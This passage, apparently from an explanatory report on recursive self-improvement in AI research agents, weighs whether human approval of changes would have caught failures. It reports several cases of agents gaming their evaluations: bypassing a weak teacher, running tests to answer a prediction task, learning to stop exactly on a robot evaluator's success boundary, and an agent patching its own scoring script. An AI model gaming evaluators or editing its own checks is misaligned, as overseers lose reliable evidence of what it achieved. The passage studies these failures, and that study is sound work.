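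In Anthropic's April project, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Another agent was supposed to predict whether code was correct, but it ran the code against tests and used the results as its answer. Anyone who knew the purpose of the research could have rejected both methods from a one-sentence description. Anthropic caught both by inspecting the results, so approval in advance would mainly have saved computing time.

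AIDE²'s false speedups are harder to catch by reading, because a kernel can look fine and still fail to speed up training. The researchers found them by running the kernels where people would use them. Either a human approver or an automated evaluator would have caught them by running the same test.

Reading AIDE²'s code would also have revealed that one of the final agent's rules had no effect on which solution it chose. The rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, but it lowered the scores without changing their order. Srikanth and colleagues also admit that they don't know which parts of the agent matter and which are leftovers, so a good reviewer would have asked for a simpler version.

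The same agent had also patched its own evaluation. One task's scoring script failed completely whenever a single test case crashed, and the patch prevented this. The repair was reasonable, but some of the rise in the grade may have come from it rather than from better research. Anthropic's Claude Code team always requires human approval for changes to the files that control its tests, and a person should see changes like this patch even when they turn out to be harmless.

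Human approval could also have made the Darwin Gödel Machine's results worse, because a reviewer might have rejected weak-looking versions whose descendants would have been the best.

### When the score that accepts a change is also the evidence

Chen, Zhu and Zheng's October 2026 audit covers 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. In 29 of them (32%), the headline results depended at least partly on the same signal that had guided or accepted the changes. In eight of those 29, the results depended on it entirely.

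The true share may be higher. An AI assistant did the first round of coding for the audit, and a person then independently coded a random sample. Where the two disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. The share was 45% in the corrected sample of 29 studies, with a 95% interval from 28% to 62%. Some of those studies use recursive self-improvement only as motivation.

Reusing the signal is a problem because a loop keeps changes that score well through luck or flaws in the evaluator, as well as real improvements. In the robotics project with 123 rounds, every skill change the system kept had passed its tests, including trials on fresh scenes, yet the robot never succeeded at the target task. The evaluator counted any reach inside a spherical boundary as successful, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface. A person watching the robot might have noticed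 this quickly.

In another case, from outside the 90 studies, a model judged its own answers. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so replacing a human approver with a different company's model might not have helped.

The audit found 24 studies whose own experiments showed gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an independent test. This count isn't a failure rate, because some of the cases concern a baseline rather than the proposed method, and most studies don't report their results in a way that would reveal the problem.

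Human approval alone doesn't solve this. Someone who approves each change because the score went up is relying on the same signal as the loop. Testing on tasks that weren't used in the selection would help with or without an approver, and 54 of the 90 studies reported such a test.

### Whether removing approval is enough

The April project and Epoch AI's test show that removing human approval isn't enough to make a loop self-improvement. In both cases, nothing the agents found was used to change the agents. Claude's agents chose and ran their own experiments, but they were training small Qwen models, which another company had made. Epoch's two models looked for a training method, but nobody used the result to train their successors.

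AIDE² is a closer case. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) argues that a system isn't self-improving if one agent does the task and a separate agent improves it. In AIDE²'s main run, the production agent wrote all 99 rewrites and never changed, so the run wasn't self-improvement by this standard. Weco calls AIDE² recursive because each rewrite it keeps becomes the starting point for the next. In a stronger sense of recursion, gains make further gains easier. That would require the new agents to be better at rewriting agents, and Weco's test of that was inconclusive.

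A few other systems have passed such a test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe MetaRSI, whose researchers made two copies of the same system. The original improver worked on one copy and an updated improver worked on the other. On the same budget, the original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. In an older system called STOP, the improved improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on the weaker GPT-3.5. Both results show that an improver can get better at improving systems, but neither shows that the gains would keep growing.

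Chen, Wang and Qu make another distinction that doesn't depend on approval. They call improvement against a fixed outside evaluator "bounded", and reserve "open-ended" for systems that also change the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. AIDE² is mostly bounded, although its patch to the scoring script shows how a system can begin to change its own evaluator without anyone planning it.

Adding a human approver to AIDE² would have taken little work. The loop kept seven rewrites in eight days, so an engineer could have read one a day. If the engineer had accepted all seven, Weco would have ended up with the same agent and still wouldn't know whether that agent was better at making improvements.
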